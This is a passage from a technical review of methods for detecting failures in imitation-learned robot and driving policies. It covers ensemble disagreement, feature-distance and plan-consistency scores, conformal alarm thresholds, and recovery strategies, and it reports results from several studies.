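In another version, the car requests a plan from the expert when the variance passes a threshold and immediately updates its models with that plan. On the hardest scenes, success rose with the number of expert plans. However, the updates can make the models forget earlier skills, a problem Filos and colleagues leave unsolved. The results date from 2020 and come from policies trained in a single simulated town, so the success rates are weak evidence about current driving systems.

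### Building the uncertainty into a policy

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement during training to prepare a policy for later reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can improve a policy only if the policy sometimes tries better actions, and behaviour cloning can rule these out too early. For instance, if the driver steered right in all four recordings of a state, the cloned policy may never try anything else there.

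Their alternative starts by treating every possible demonstrator as equally likely, then averages over them according to how well each fits the recordings. When states and actions can be counted, this gives

probability of an action = (times the demonstrator chose it + 1) / (recordings of the state + number of actions)

If the options are left, straight and right, four recordings of right give that action a probability of 5/7, or 71%, and 400 recordings give it 99.5%. Ordinary cloning fails to express this difference between four and 400 examples. The full method mixes a small share of these probabilities into the cloned policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixed policy keeps cloning's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, while still sampling the actions the demonstrator might take. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere is less efficient because it harms performance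 in states where the correct action is already clear.

Robots rarely see exactly the same state twice, so the practical version estimates the uncertainty with an ensemble:

1. The software makes many resampled copies of the demonstrations, drawing examples at random with replacement.
2. It trains a network on each copy to predict the action with squared error.
3. For each recorded state, it measures how much the networks' predictions vary.
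4. It trains one diffusion policy on the recorded actions plus random noise, with more noise where the predictions varied more.

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated LIBERO tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the new policy succeeded in 23.5% of runs and an ordinary clone in 22.2%. The robot then made 2,000 attempts, and another network learned from them to rate actions. When the robot sampled several actions and took the highest-rated one, success rose to 63.4% with the new policy and 36.3% with the clone. With noise of the same strength in every state, the success rate was 47.6%.

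The clone and the new policy were each trained on ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot with a real robot arm. 100 practice attempts raised the clone's successes from 3 to 5 out of 20 runs, and the new policy's from 7 to 13.

A further experiment on a simulated lifting task tested whether a wider range of actions helped by making the practice data more informative or by providing better actions to choose from at the end. Success was 68.1% when the ordinary clone both collected the practice data and supplied the actions, and 81.3% when the new policy did both. When the clone collected the data and the new policy supplied the actions, success was 82.7%, so the benefit came mainly from having better actions to choose from.

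This method doesn't detect unfamiliar states. It adds noise only to recorded states, so training still doesn't determine how widely the policy's actions spread half a metre off centre. The trained policy also combines the demonstrator's real variation and the uncertainty from missing data into one spread, and an observer can't separate the two.

### Ensembles of large robot policies

Training several VLAs from scratch is too expensive for most groups. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tune one pretrained model several times, with the data in a different random order each time. Their score for flow policies, *velocity-field disagreement*, compares two models that start from the same noise. It takes the squared distance between their predicted directions at several points between pure noise (t = 0) and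 the finished action chunk (t = 1). Each squared distance is multiplied by t/(1 − t), so a difference at t = 0.9 counts nine times as much as the same difference at t = 0.5. The weighted average approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' action distributions.

With two models, an alarm based on this score reached a balanced accuracy of 72% across a block-pushing simulation, LIBERO-Plus and real-robot tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. An alarm based on how widely one policy's sampled actions spread reached 61%. Disagreement also left 81% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58% and 54% for two methods that detect unfamiliar observations. Avoiding these false alarms matters because a capable robot can handle many new scenes.

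Römer and colleagues also measured what the comparison costs on the real robot:

| What the software compares | Balanced accuracy | Extra time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned models | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two fine-tuned models | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two fine-tuned models, with a single comparison | 70% | 32 ms |
| One model and a copy with small random changes to its weights | 68% | 29 ms |

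The last option needs no second round of training. Lee and Har developed a similar method for π₀.₅, using four altered copies of the model that all start from the same noise. On LIBERO-PRO with changed object positions, it separated failures from successes better than the spread of sampled actions did. The AUROC rose slightly on the Spatial and Goal suites, to 0.961 and 0.891. On Object, where the spread had been useless, it rose to 0.640, which means the method still ranked more than a third of the failure-success pairs wrongly.

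Disagreement can also score well by identifying which tasks a policy does badly, which is easier than spotting a failure within a task. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, repeated part of Römer and colleagues' work with SmolVLA on ten tasks. Disagreement between two models before the robot moved predicted which tasks it would do badly, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Counting the demonstrations of each task gave 0.82. Within a task, after further training, disagreement predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance.

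Chance accounts for some of this, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same starting scene. When Keller and colleagues altered the images and instructions, the within-task figure rose to 0.75. Römer and colleagues' alarm also had an easier task in one respect, because it could use data from the run as it went wrong.

### When the models are wrong together

Agreement between models is good evidence that a state is familiar only if the models could have disagreed. If three driving networks all predict "straight" in heavy snow, each with probability 0.90, the variance between them is zero even just before a bend. Likewise, if all three learned to brake only when the brake light is on, none will brake for a pedestrian while the light is off, and the variance will again be low. Adding a fourth network trained in the same way would not help.

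Fine-tuned VLAs have even more in common, because they share pretrained weights as well as demonstrations and architecture. Keller and colleagues cite earlier studies finding that even separately trained networks often learned similar functions. No experiment on these VLAs isolates the effect of shared pretraining, so it is unclear how many missed failures it causes.

The altered scenes give some idea of where agreement misleads. Keller and colleagues measured how well disagreement between two separately trained SmolVLA policies distinguished an altered starting scene from a normal one:

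| Change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 |
| Instruction translated into German | 0.99 |
| One typing error in a word that names no object | 0.82 |
| Target object moved 10 cm | 0.69 |
| Target object turned by 90 degrees | 0.59 |

The two policies reacted more to a typing error than to a moved target, although moving objects brought success close to zero in many of the LIBERO-PRO tests. In Keller and colleagues' own tests, some changes to the scene lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points.

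The second model also takes a lot of compute, even for SmolVLA, which is small for a VLA. Training it and computing the disagreement took about 15 GPU-hours over 15 rounds of fine-tuning. A score based on a single policy's internal features took about 15 minutes and did about as well on most of the tests.

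## Detecting failure from features, losses and inconsistent plans

An engineer who can't run a second model can still monitor the policy itself. At each step, software computes a score from the policy's inputs, internal computations or plans, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some scores measure how unusual the input is, while others measure how much the sampled actions vary or how often the plan changes. Only some of these scores can detect a failure when the policy's actions show no sign of uncertainty.

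### Distance from familiar inputs

A novelty score compares the current input with inputs from demonstrations or successful runs. It usually works on the policy's internal features instead of raw pixels, because changes in the features are more likely to affect the action.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses *random network distillation*. Two small networks receive the same image features. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs. It tends to be large in a new scene, because the second network never learned to match the first one there.

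*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FAIL-Detect, whose best-performing score uses a flow model trained on observations. The model turns an observation into a noise vector, unlike a flow policy, which turns noise into actions. Familiar observations become standard Gaussian noise, and the score is the vector's squared length. For a vector with 100 entries, standard Gaussian noise has an average squared length of 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, so an observation that scores 200 is almost certainly unfamiliar.

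The *Mahalanobis distance* needs no extra network. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, run the finished policy once over its fine-tuning data and record the features just before the last layer. From these they compute the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The squared distance of a new feature vector f is

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

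Suppose there are only two features, x and y, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For the cloned car, x might measure how far to the right the lane appears and y how sharply the policy is about to steer right. The formula becomes

d² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

d² is 4.2 when both features equal 2, but 80 when x is 2 and y is −2. The two points are the same Euclidean distance from the average, and neither feature has an extreme value. The second point has a larger d² because the lane is to the right and the car is about to steer left, a combination that the demonstrations hardly ever contain.

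The real features have 1,024 dimensions for each position in the action chunk. Seligmann and colleagues compute a separate distance for each position and keep the largest. The features of a flow policy also depend on the random noise it starts from, so the researchers use the same noise every time to ensure that any change in the score comes from the observation.

### Successes in new scenes, failures in old ones

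Even a perfect novelty score would raise some false alarms and miss some failures. A robot trained to fold white towels may fold a green one just as well, and it may drop an object in the same scene where it trained.

Römer and colleagues sorted runs by their outcome and by whether the scene had been altered. The hardest comparison is between successes in altered scenes and failures in ordinary ones. Their random-network score, averaged over five tasks, was clearly higher for the failures. This is plausible because, even in an ordinary scene, a mistake leads to observations that may be missing from the successful runs. An older method, which measures the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar features, raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs.

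Xu and colleagues had more trouble with false alarms on real robots. They started a towel-folding task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and they gave a spill-cleaning robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds set in ordinary scenes, most of their scores flagged too many successes, and some flagged nearly all of them. They note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved to count as failures. That may be fair for a few, but an operator who gets an alarm in nearly every run will soon ignore it. The same thresholds did work in simulation when the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm mid-run.

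### Scatter among sampled actions

The uncertainty of a diffusion or flow policy shows only in how its sampled actions differ, and their variance is misleading when the demonstrator had more than one good option. Römer and colleagues measure entropy instead. They sample a batch of action chunks for the same observation, sort the values for each future step into bins, calculate how evenly the samples fill the bins, and add up the results over the chunk.

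The table applies both measures to 100 sampled steering angles.

| Sampled angles | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All in one narrow bin | About 0 | 0 |
| Half at −10 degrees, half at +10 (traffic cone ahead) | 100 | 0.69 |
| Spread evenly over ten 1-degree bins around zero | About 8 | 2.30 |

Variance is highest at the cone, where the policy has two clear plans. Entropy is highest in the last row, where it has none.

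FIPER, Römer and colleagues' detector, sounds an alarm only if novelty and entropy are both high over a window of recent steps. Across three simulated and two real tasks, its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 74% for entropy alone and 67% for novelty alone. On average, the alarm sounded 30% of the way through the time allowed.

This rule cannot detect a failure when the policy's samples agree, however unfamiliar the scene is. FIPER still flagged 91% of failures, which suggests that the policy's samples disagreed in most of them. But it also flagged 35% of successes, so its thresholds were easy to exceed. A stricter setting flagged 16% of successes but only 72% of failures.

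*Diff-DAgger* (2024) uses the policy's own training loss. It adds fresh noise to the action chunk the policy has just produced, measures how badly the network predicts its usual training target, and averages the error over many noise samples. The error should be small in familiar scenes, because training minimised the same quantity there.

A policy that perfectly replays one demonstration would get the same score in the wrong scene as in the right one. By the flow formula given earlier, a network that has memorised a single chunk always predicts a flow straight towards it, so its loss is zero whatever noise the software adds.

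### Plans that keep changing

A policy that executes only part of each chunk plans for some moments twice. If it plans 20 commands and executes 10, the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) tests whether large differences between such plans are associated with failure. Its score, STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), is the statistical distance between batches of chunks sampled at consecutive steps, measured where the chunks overlap.

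A policy can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for instance by repeating a useless motion. The complete system, Sentinel, therefore runs STAC alongside a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that this approach needs no recordings of failures.

STAC adds up its distances over a run, so the total can be high just because the run is long. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones. Römer and colleagues found that such totals detected failures much better on tasks where this difference was large, so the totals may partly measure how long a run has lasted. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, STAC usually raised an alarm only after an average successful run would have ended. Seligmann and colleagues removed the difference in length by continuing every run to the time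 limit, even after the robot had succeeded.

Their own score, action chunk consistency (ACC), needs no extra samples. It averages the difference between the old and new planned hand positions, then divides by the distance the new plan covers in that direction, because the same difference matters more when the hand is moving slowly and precisely. Suppose the old plan puts the hand at 1, 2 and 3 cm and the new one puts it at 1, 1.5 and 2 cm. The average difference is 0.5 cm over a distance of 1 cm, so the score is 0.5. In a faster movement, the old plan might be 10, 20 and 30 cm and the new one 10, 20.5 and 31 cm. The average difference is again 0.5 cm, but the new plan covers 21 cm, so the score is about 0.02.

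A single change of plan is often harmless, so each new score makes up only a tenth of a running average. Starting from zero, one score of 1 raises the average to 0.1, and ten in a row raise it to 0.65.

### VLA-FAIL on six real tasks

VLA-FAIL sounds an alarm if either the feature distance or ACC is too high. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with π₀.₅ and X-VLA on six tasks:

- Blocks: stack one small block on another.
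- Drawer: open a drawer, put all the red blocks in it and close it.
- Cups: put any cup into a larger one.
- Kitchen: move a toy carrot from a pan to a pot, replace the lid and put the pan in the sink.
- Stack T: stand one T-shaped object on top of another.
- Mixer: put the cup named in the instruction into a toy mixer.

They fine-tuned both policies on 100 demonstrations per task and ran each about 80 times per task, although the number ranged from 62 to 235. In some runs they moved or recoloured objects, or added distractors, but the task was always possible.

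They rated each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, and recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm. If 31 of 100 runs fail and the alarm sounds in 40, including 25 of the failures, precision is 63% and recall is 81%. The area is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the failure rate.

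The table gives the results for π₀.₅.

| Task | Failure rate | Action entropy | Denoising loss | STAC | ACC | Feature distance | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
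| Stack T | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

No detector exceeded 0.63 on Cups, even though Seligmann and colleagues tuned ACC's settings on that task. The demonstrations include every possible pairing of cups, so the policy may switch harmlessly from one pair to another. This can't fully explain the low scores, because ACC reached 0.97 with X-VLA on the same task.

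The combined detector, VLA-FAIL, did worse than ACC alone on three of the six tasks. The drop was largest on Kitchen, where the feature distance was unreliable and its score depended heavily on which fixed noise sample the researchers used. But with X-VLA, VLA-FAIL scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on all six tasks. Its main advantage is that it never failed completely, whereas STAC scored below the failure rate on five of the six X-VLA tasks and 0.98 on the sixth, Cups. On LIBERO-Plus, STAC scored at least 0.99 with X-VLA but no more than 0.50 with π₀.₅.

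The choice of features mattered more than the distance formula. On the same fixed-noise features of π₀.₅, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.72, the random-network score 0.73 and the flow density 0.76. With freshly sampled noise, the random-network score fell to 0.49.

ACC worked best when a failing robot made fast, jerky movements. The feature distance tended to catch more failures when the policy repeated an action endlessly or fell back on a default action that did not suit the scene. An onlooker is more likely to miss these smoother failures. VLA-FAIL can still miss failures where both the features and the plans look normal, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

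### Whether failing policies show doubt

The entropy results test whether policies fail confidently. If a policy's sampled actions scatter more in failed runs than in successful ones, entropy should score well above the failure rate. It did for π₀.₅ on Kitchen and Mixer, so the policy was measurably uncertain in those failures. On Drawer, entropy scored 0.31 against a failure rate of 0.28, so it gave almost no warning.

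The task alone does not explain this. With X-VLA, entropy scored 0.89 on Drawer, where the failure rate was 0.29, and well above the failure rate on the other five tasks. The same was true of both policies in all four LIBERO-Plus suites.

The Drawer result is consistent with confident failure but does not prove it, because π₀.₅'s samples could have scattered widely in successful runs too. The bin sizes also depended on a scaling factor that the researchers tuned for each policy but not for each task, so the bins may have suited Drawer poorly. But STAC scored 0.72 there and the feature distance 0.69, so other measures did pick up signs of failure. The samples may have agreed at each step while the plan changed between steps, as with the car that swerves from side to side with high action confidence.

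The evidence for confident failure is stronger for OpenVLA's token probabilities. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four alarms based on these probabilities in LIBERO-10, where the policy failed about half the time. The alarms had a balanced accuracy between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing. Entropy computed from ten sampled actions did a little better, at about 60%.

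Policies therefore do not always fail confidently, and several of those tested usually showed some warning signs. But engineers cannot assume that a new policy will, because π₀.₅ showed clear signs on Mixer and almost none on Drawer after the same kind of training.

### Training on failures

A detector can also learn to recognize failure from examples. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a VLA's internal features, from both successful and failed runs, to output a single score for the likelihood of failure. It relies on the finding that these features contain similar information about success and failure across tasks. The paper tests the detector with OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST on tasks that were not in the detector's training data.

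The labels are a weakness of this approach. If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then misses the bowl, most of the steps in the failed run were fine, but SAFE labels all of them as failure. Park and colleagues train their detector, Hide-and-Seek, with two different rules:

1. The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
2. Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest jump must exceed the average before it by a set margin.

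The first rule lets training determine which moment indicates failure, and the second keeps the score high after that moment. Labelling every step as failure instead reduced balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points with both OpenVLA and π₀.

The next table compares the detectors' balanced accuracy on the tasks they were trained on and on new tasks. The SAFE figures are for the stronger of its two versions, and the Mahalanobis distance here also used features from failed runs.

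| Policy and tests | Mahalanobis, seen / new | SAFE, seen / new | Hide-and-Seek, seen / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 67% / 51% | 82% / 78% | 85% / 83% |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 79% / 63% | 87% / 80% | 89% / 89% |
| π₀.₅, VLABench (simulation) | 64% / 61% | 79% / 64% | 86% / 71% |
| π₀.₅, real cube tasks | 68% / 68% | 99% / 80% | 97% / 91% |

On new tasks, the Mahalanobis distance predicted OpenVLA's failures no better than guessing. When the whole task is new, a run's distance from the old tasks is a poor guide to whether it will fail. The trained detectors did better, but the new tasks came from the same benchmark or the same robot as the old ones. These detectors also need failed runs to train on, and collecting those on a real robot can cause damage.

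### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can check video of the robot for failures without access to the policy's features or actions. In principle, it could detect that the robot has picked up the wrong object, even if its movements were smooth and consistent.

Park and colleagues compared their detector, Hide-and-Seek, with Qwen3-VL-8B, which judged each frame using the video up to that point. Qwen's balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with 84% for Hide-and-Seek, and it took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with a thousandth of a second. The comparison was somewhat harsh on Qwen, because a single frame judged as failure counted against the entire run, so every additional frame was another chance for a false alarm.

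*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests models on an easier task, judging an attempt after it has finished. It uses 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, and 1,176 of those attempts were failures. The best of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% balanced accuracy. That model dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Accuracy depended on what the model had to see. In one set of recordings, with clear grasping and positioning errors, the two best models reached 90% and 95%. In assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, no model exceeded 60%. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average by 2.3 percentage points. It corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

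Navasardyan and colleagues also report that the models tend to label an attempt a success when the evidence is unclear. In one recording, the robot drops an apple before it reaches the bowl, yet Gemma 4 wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. They base this claim on an informal reading of one model's errors, but it fits another result, in which Gemini recognised only 40% of 30 failed attempts. A monitor with this bias would be most likely to miss failures that are hard to see.

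All five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures scored below the general models they came from, though two of the differences were tiny. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 81% on a test in which 80% of the attempts were failures. But on a balanced set of 60 attempts, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

### Costs and blind spots

The times in this table come from different computers and policies, so only large differences mean much. Most of the methods need some successful runs to set the alarm threshold.

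| Method | Data needed for the score | Cost per step | Failures it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow density (FAIL-Detect) | Successful demonstrations | 33 to 40 ms | Those in familiar-looking states |
| Denoising loss (*Diff-DAgger*) | None beyond the policy | Many extra network evaluations; 32 samples were too slow for real-time use with VLAs | A clean replay of the wrong demonstration |
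| Novelty and entropy (FIPER) | Successful runs | A batch of sampled chunks; 32 were too slow for real-time use with VLAs | Any in which the samples agree |
| Changing plans (STAC) | None beyond the policy | 1.45 s with 256 samples | Those with a steady but wrong plan |
| VLA-FAIL | The fine-tuning data | 1 to 3 ms | Those with normal features and a steady plan |
| *SAFE* | Successful and failed runs | One small network | Those unlike its training failures |
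| Hide-and-Seek | Successful and failed runs | 1 ms | Those unlike its training failures |
| Vision-language model | None | 2.3 s | A loose grip, or a part not fully inserted |

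## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing what to do when it sounds

An engineer using a detector has to decide how high its score can rise before the robot reacts, and how the robot should react. A low threshold interrupts many runs that would have succeeded, while a high one lets more failures go undetected. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, can set the threshold from successful runs alone and limit the rate of false alarms.

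### A threshold from 99 successful runs

For an error level of 5%, the procedure is short:

1. The robot completes 99 successful rollouts that played no part in training the policy or the detector. These are the calibration rollouts.
2. For each one, the software records the highest score the detector reached at any moment.
3. The software sorts the 99 scores, and the 95th smallest becomes the threshold.
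4. In use, the alarm sounds whenever the score rises above the threshold.

Suppose the robot completes another successful rollout under the same conditions. When that rollout's highest score is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the policy.

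Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give a general rule for setting the threshold in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. If the scores of n calibration examples are sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold for an error level α is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 rollouts and a 5% error level, that is the highest score. With fewer than 19 rollouts at the same level, the position is past the end of the list, so no finite threshold carries the guarantee.

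The guarantee for a whole run depends on each rollout contributing one number. Agia uses the total of the STAC score, which can only grow during a run, so the final total is also the highest and the resulting limit covers a false alarm at any point in the run. In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) instead pooled the scores of individual frames from ten successful runs. At an error level of 5% per frame, a run of 100 independent frames would set off at least one false alarm 99.4% of the time. Neighbouring frames are not independent, but the detector's balanced accuracy at that level was still only 51%, about the same as guessing. It rose to 95% at a level of 0.1%. A threshold chosen this way can work well, but it has no guarantee for whole runs.

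### What the 5% leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms among successful runs but not missed failures. A detector that produced random numbers would also have a 5% false alarm rate, and it would catch only about 5% of failures. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about conformal prediction in general, where the guarantee holds for any score but a bad score makes the result useless.

The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration rollouts. An engineer has only one set, and with 99 rollouts the actual false alarm rate has a 90% chance of being between about 2% and 9%. More rollouts narrow this range, and a stricter threshold can allow for it.

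The false alarm rate also averages over different kinds of run. If 95% of successful runs involve white towels and 5% involve green ones, a rate of 3% for white towels and 43% for green ones averages to 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the rate separately for every kind of input without further assumptions.

Most importantly for covariate shift, the new successful runs must resemble the old ones. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) requires the scores used for calibration to be representative of those the system meets in use. In towel-folding tests by Xu and colleagues, adding an unfamiliar blue spatula violated this requirement, and most detectors flagged too many successful runs. Retraining the policy can also violate it, because the new policy produces different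 features and plans. The guarantee is therefore weakest in new settings, where an engineer most wants an alarm.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a detector flags only 5% of successful rollouts, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 rollouts and 5% of them fail. A detector that catches 80% of the failures flags 40 of the 50, but it also flags 5% of the 950 successes, or 47.5 on average, so fewer than half of its alarms are real. The next table shows the same detector with different policy failure rates.

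| Failure rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

An alarm is therefore less likely to signal a real failure when the policy is better. Many of the detectors described earlier were tested on policies that failed in at least a third of their runs, where this effect is small.

At a 5% failure rate, the robot reacts 87.5 times to prevent at most 40 failures, so reacting is worthwhile only if a failure is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a reaction. At a 1% failure rate, it must be more than about 7 times as bad. Using two minutes of an operator's time may be worthwhile to avoid a broken gripper but not to avoid a badly folded towel.

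### Stopping

A robot arm that has not touched anything yet can usually just stop. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop, and something has to steer it while it brakes. If it stops in a motorway lane, the driver behind may hit it. An arm carrying a pan of hot oil is also hard to stop safely, because cutting the power may drop the pan and freezing the arm may leave the pan over the flame.

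Stopping safely is a small task of its own, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder or setting down a pan. It needs a fallback controller that works in the unfamiliar state, and the learned policy is a poor candidate because its behaviour there set off the alarm. Engineers can write simple fallbacks by hand for some machines, but one that sets down a pan still has to find a clear surface.

How quickly the robot must stop depends on the failure. Agia argues that erratic movements call for a fast reaction, whereas a slower check is enough when the robot is merely making no progress. Stopping leaves the task unfinished in either case. Zheng and colleagues do not count it as a recovery method, because it only ends the run early.

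### Asking a person

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. In their system, KnowNo, a language model chooses the robot's next step. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter, the model writes four possible next steps. The software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.

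Calibration on scenarios with known answers sets the minimum probability an option needs to pass. If that minimum is 0.25 and the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal bowl, both pass and the robot asks which one the person meant. If only one option passes, the robot goes ahead. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and a stricter threshold, so that their guarantee held with 99% probability for the particular calibration set they collected.

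The user chooses a success rate, and the robot then completes at least that share of new tasks, provided the tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios and the person helping always answers correctly. In plans with several steps, earlier actions change what the robot sees later, so Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

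The method still relies on the model's own confidence in its actions. In an unfamiliar kitchen, a robot whose model assigns 0.97 confidence to the metal bowl will put it in the microwave without asking for help. The guarantee also applies only to the choice of step, so it does not cover a robot that chooses the right bowl and drops it.

With KnowNo, the robot asks a question and then carries on. In robot-gated DAgger, an alarm hands control to an expert, whose recorded actions become training data. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how the timing of this handover affects what the policy learns. An early handover wastes the expert's time on movements the policy already does well. If the handover comes late, the recording starts after the mistake and may leave out the behaviour the policy lacked.

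In an experiment on a simulated drawer task with an object at an unfamiliar angle, the expert took over at one of six fixed times. Each version of the policy trained on the same number of expert actions. After training, the policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% of the time when the expert had taken over at step 80.

TimelyDAgger begins with a threshold from successful runs, using the distance between the policy's current features and the main directions of variation in familiar ones. After each handover, it compares the expert's first actions with the policy's:

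- If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the handover was probably too late, and the software lowers the threshold.
- If there was no such reversal and the policy would have acted much as the expert did, the handover was probably too early, and the software raises the threshold.
- Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

Each change multiplies the threshold by a fixed factor. With a step size of 0.1, for instance, the threshold falls by about 10% or rises by about 11%. The 5% guarantee no longer applies once the threshold changes, but the alarm gradually adapts to the task.

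TimelyDAgger gave the highest success rate after training in 13 of 15 combinations of task and policy, and it also did best at inserting a cable with a real robot. In the simulations, however, the expert was a program, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that it could finish the task from any state where it took over. The results therefore show how useful the recordings were for training, but not whether a person taking over at the same moment could have prevented damage. The best time to take over for learning may well be later than the best time for safety.

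### Going back to an earlier state

A robot can sometimes recover from an error by backing up to an earlier point in the task. Before the robot starts work, Rewind-IL uses a vision-language model to find moments in the demonstration videos that would make good restarting points, such as just after the gripper has closed on a cup. It then stores the policy's internal features for each of these checkpoints.

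During a run, the robot tracks which checkpoint the current scene resembles most and saves the arm's position when the resemblance was greatest. If the alarm sounds, the robot moves its arm back to the position saved for the most suitable checkpoint, discards its planned actions and starts again from there. If someone has reopened a drawer the robot had closed, the scene again resembles an earlier checkpoint, and the robot can return to that one.

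Zheng and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with a two-armed robot, using 20 rollouts per task. In half the tests, an operator disturbed every run until part of the task visibly failed. They also replaced the alarm and the return rule one at a time.

| Alarm and return rule | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL's alarm, going back only until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |
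| FAIL-Detect's alarm, going back to a checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Rewind-IL's alarm, going back to a checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |

Where the robot returned to mattered much more than which of the two alarms it used. A robot that went back only until its score looked normal was still on the path that had led to the failure.

One retry would have raised success from 66.7% to 89% if every undisturbed failure had set off the alarm and each retry had been an independent attempt with the same chance of success. Success rose only to 80%, so some failures must have gone undetected or happened again on the retry. Towel folding improved least, from 60% to 65%, and the detector caught only half of the failures there. Returning to a checkpoint also does not help a policy that cannot do the task from there.

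The method restores the arm's position but does not undo other changes, such as a dropped cup or spilled oil. As future work, Zheng and colleagues propose checking the scene before the arm returns. The direct return also needs a clear path, which their tasks provided. In a cluttered workspace, they suggest retracing the recent movements in reverse or using a motion planner. These approaches all assume the robot can go back to an earlier position, which a car on a motorway cannot do.

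### Spending more computation first

Some unfamiliar scenes are ones the policy can handle with a little help. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, give the robot three choices before it makes its first movement. Software measures how far the image and instruction are from those of earlier successful runs, and a small network turns that distance into a decision:

- **Act:** the policy starts at once.
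- **Think:** the policy's vision-language model describes the scene and suggests intermediate goals. The software adds this text to the instruction and measures the distance again. The robot acts only if the result now looks familiar, and otherwise abstains.
- **Abstain:** the robot does not start.

They tested the method with SmolVLA and π₀ in 1,440 episodes of ordinary and altered LIBERO tasks. The robot abstained in 682 episodes, 641 of which (94%) would have failed. The policies on their own failed in somewhat more than half of all episodes, so abstaining at random would have been right about that often. The 94% is much better, but it partly reflects the high failure rate. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, the π₀ version caught 80% of failures and wrongly abstained in 12% of successes. If only 5% of runs failed, those rates would give about 40 real alarms and more than 110 false ones in 1,000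 runs.

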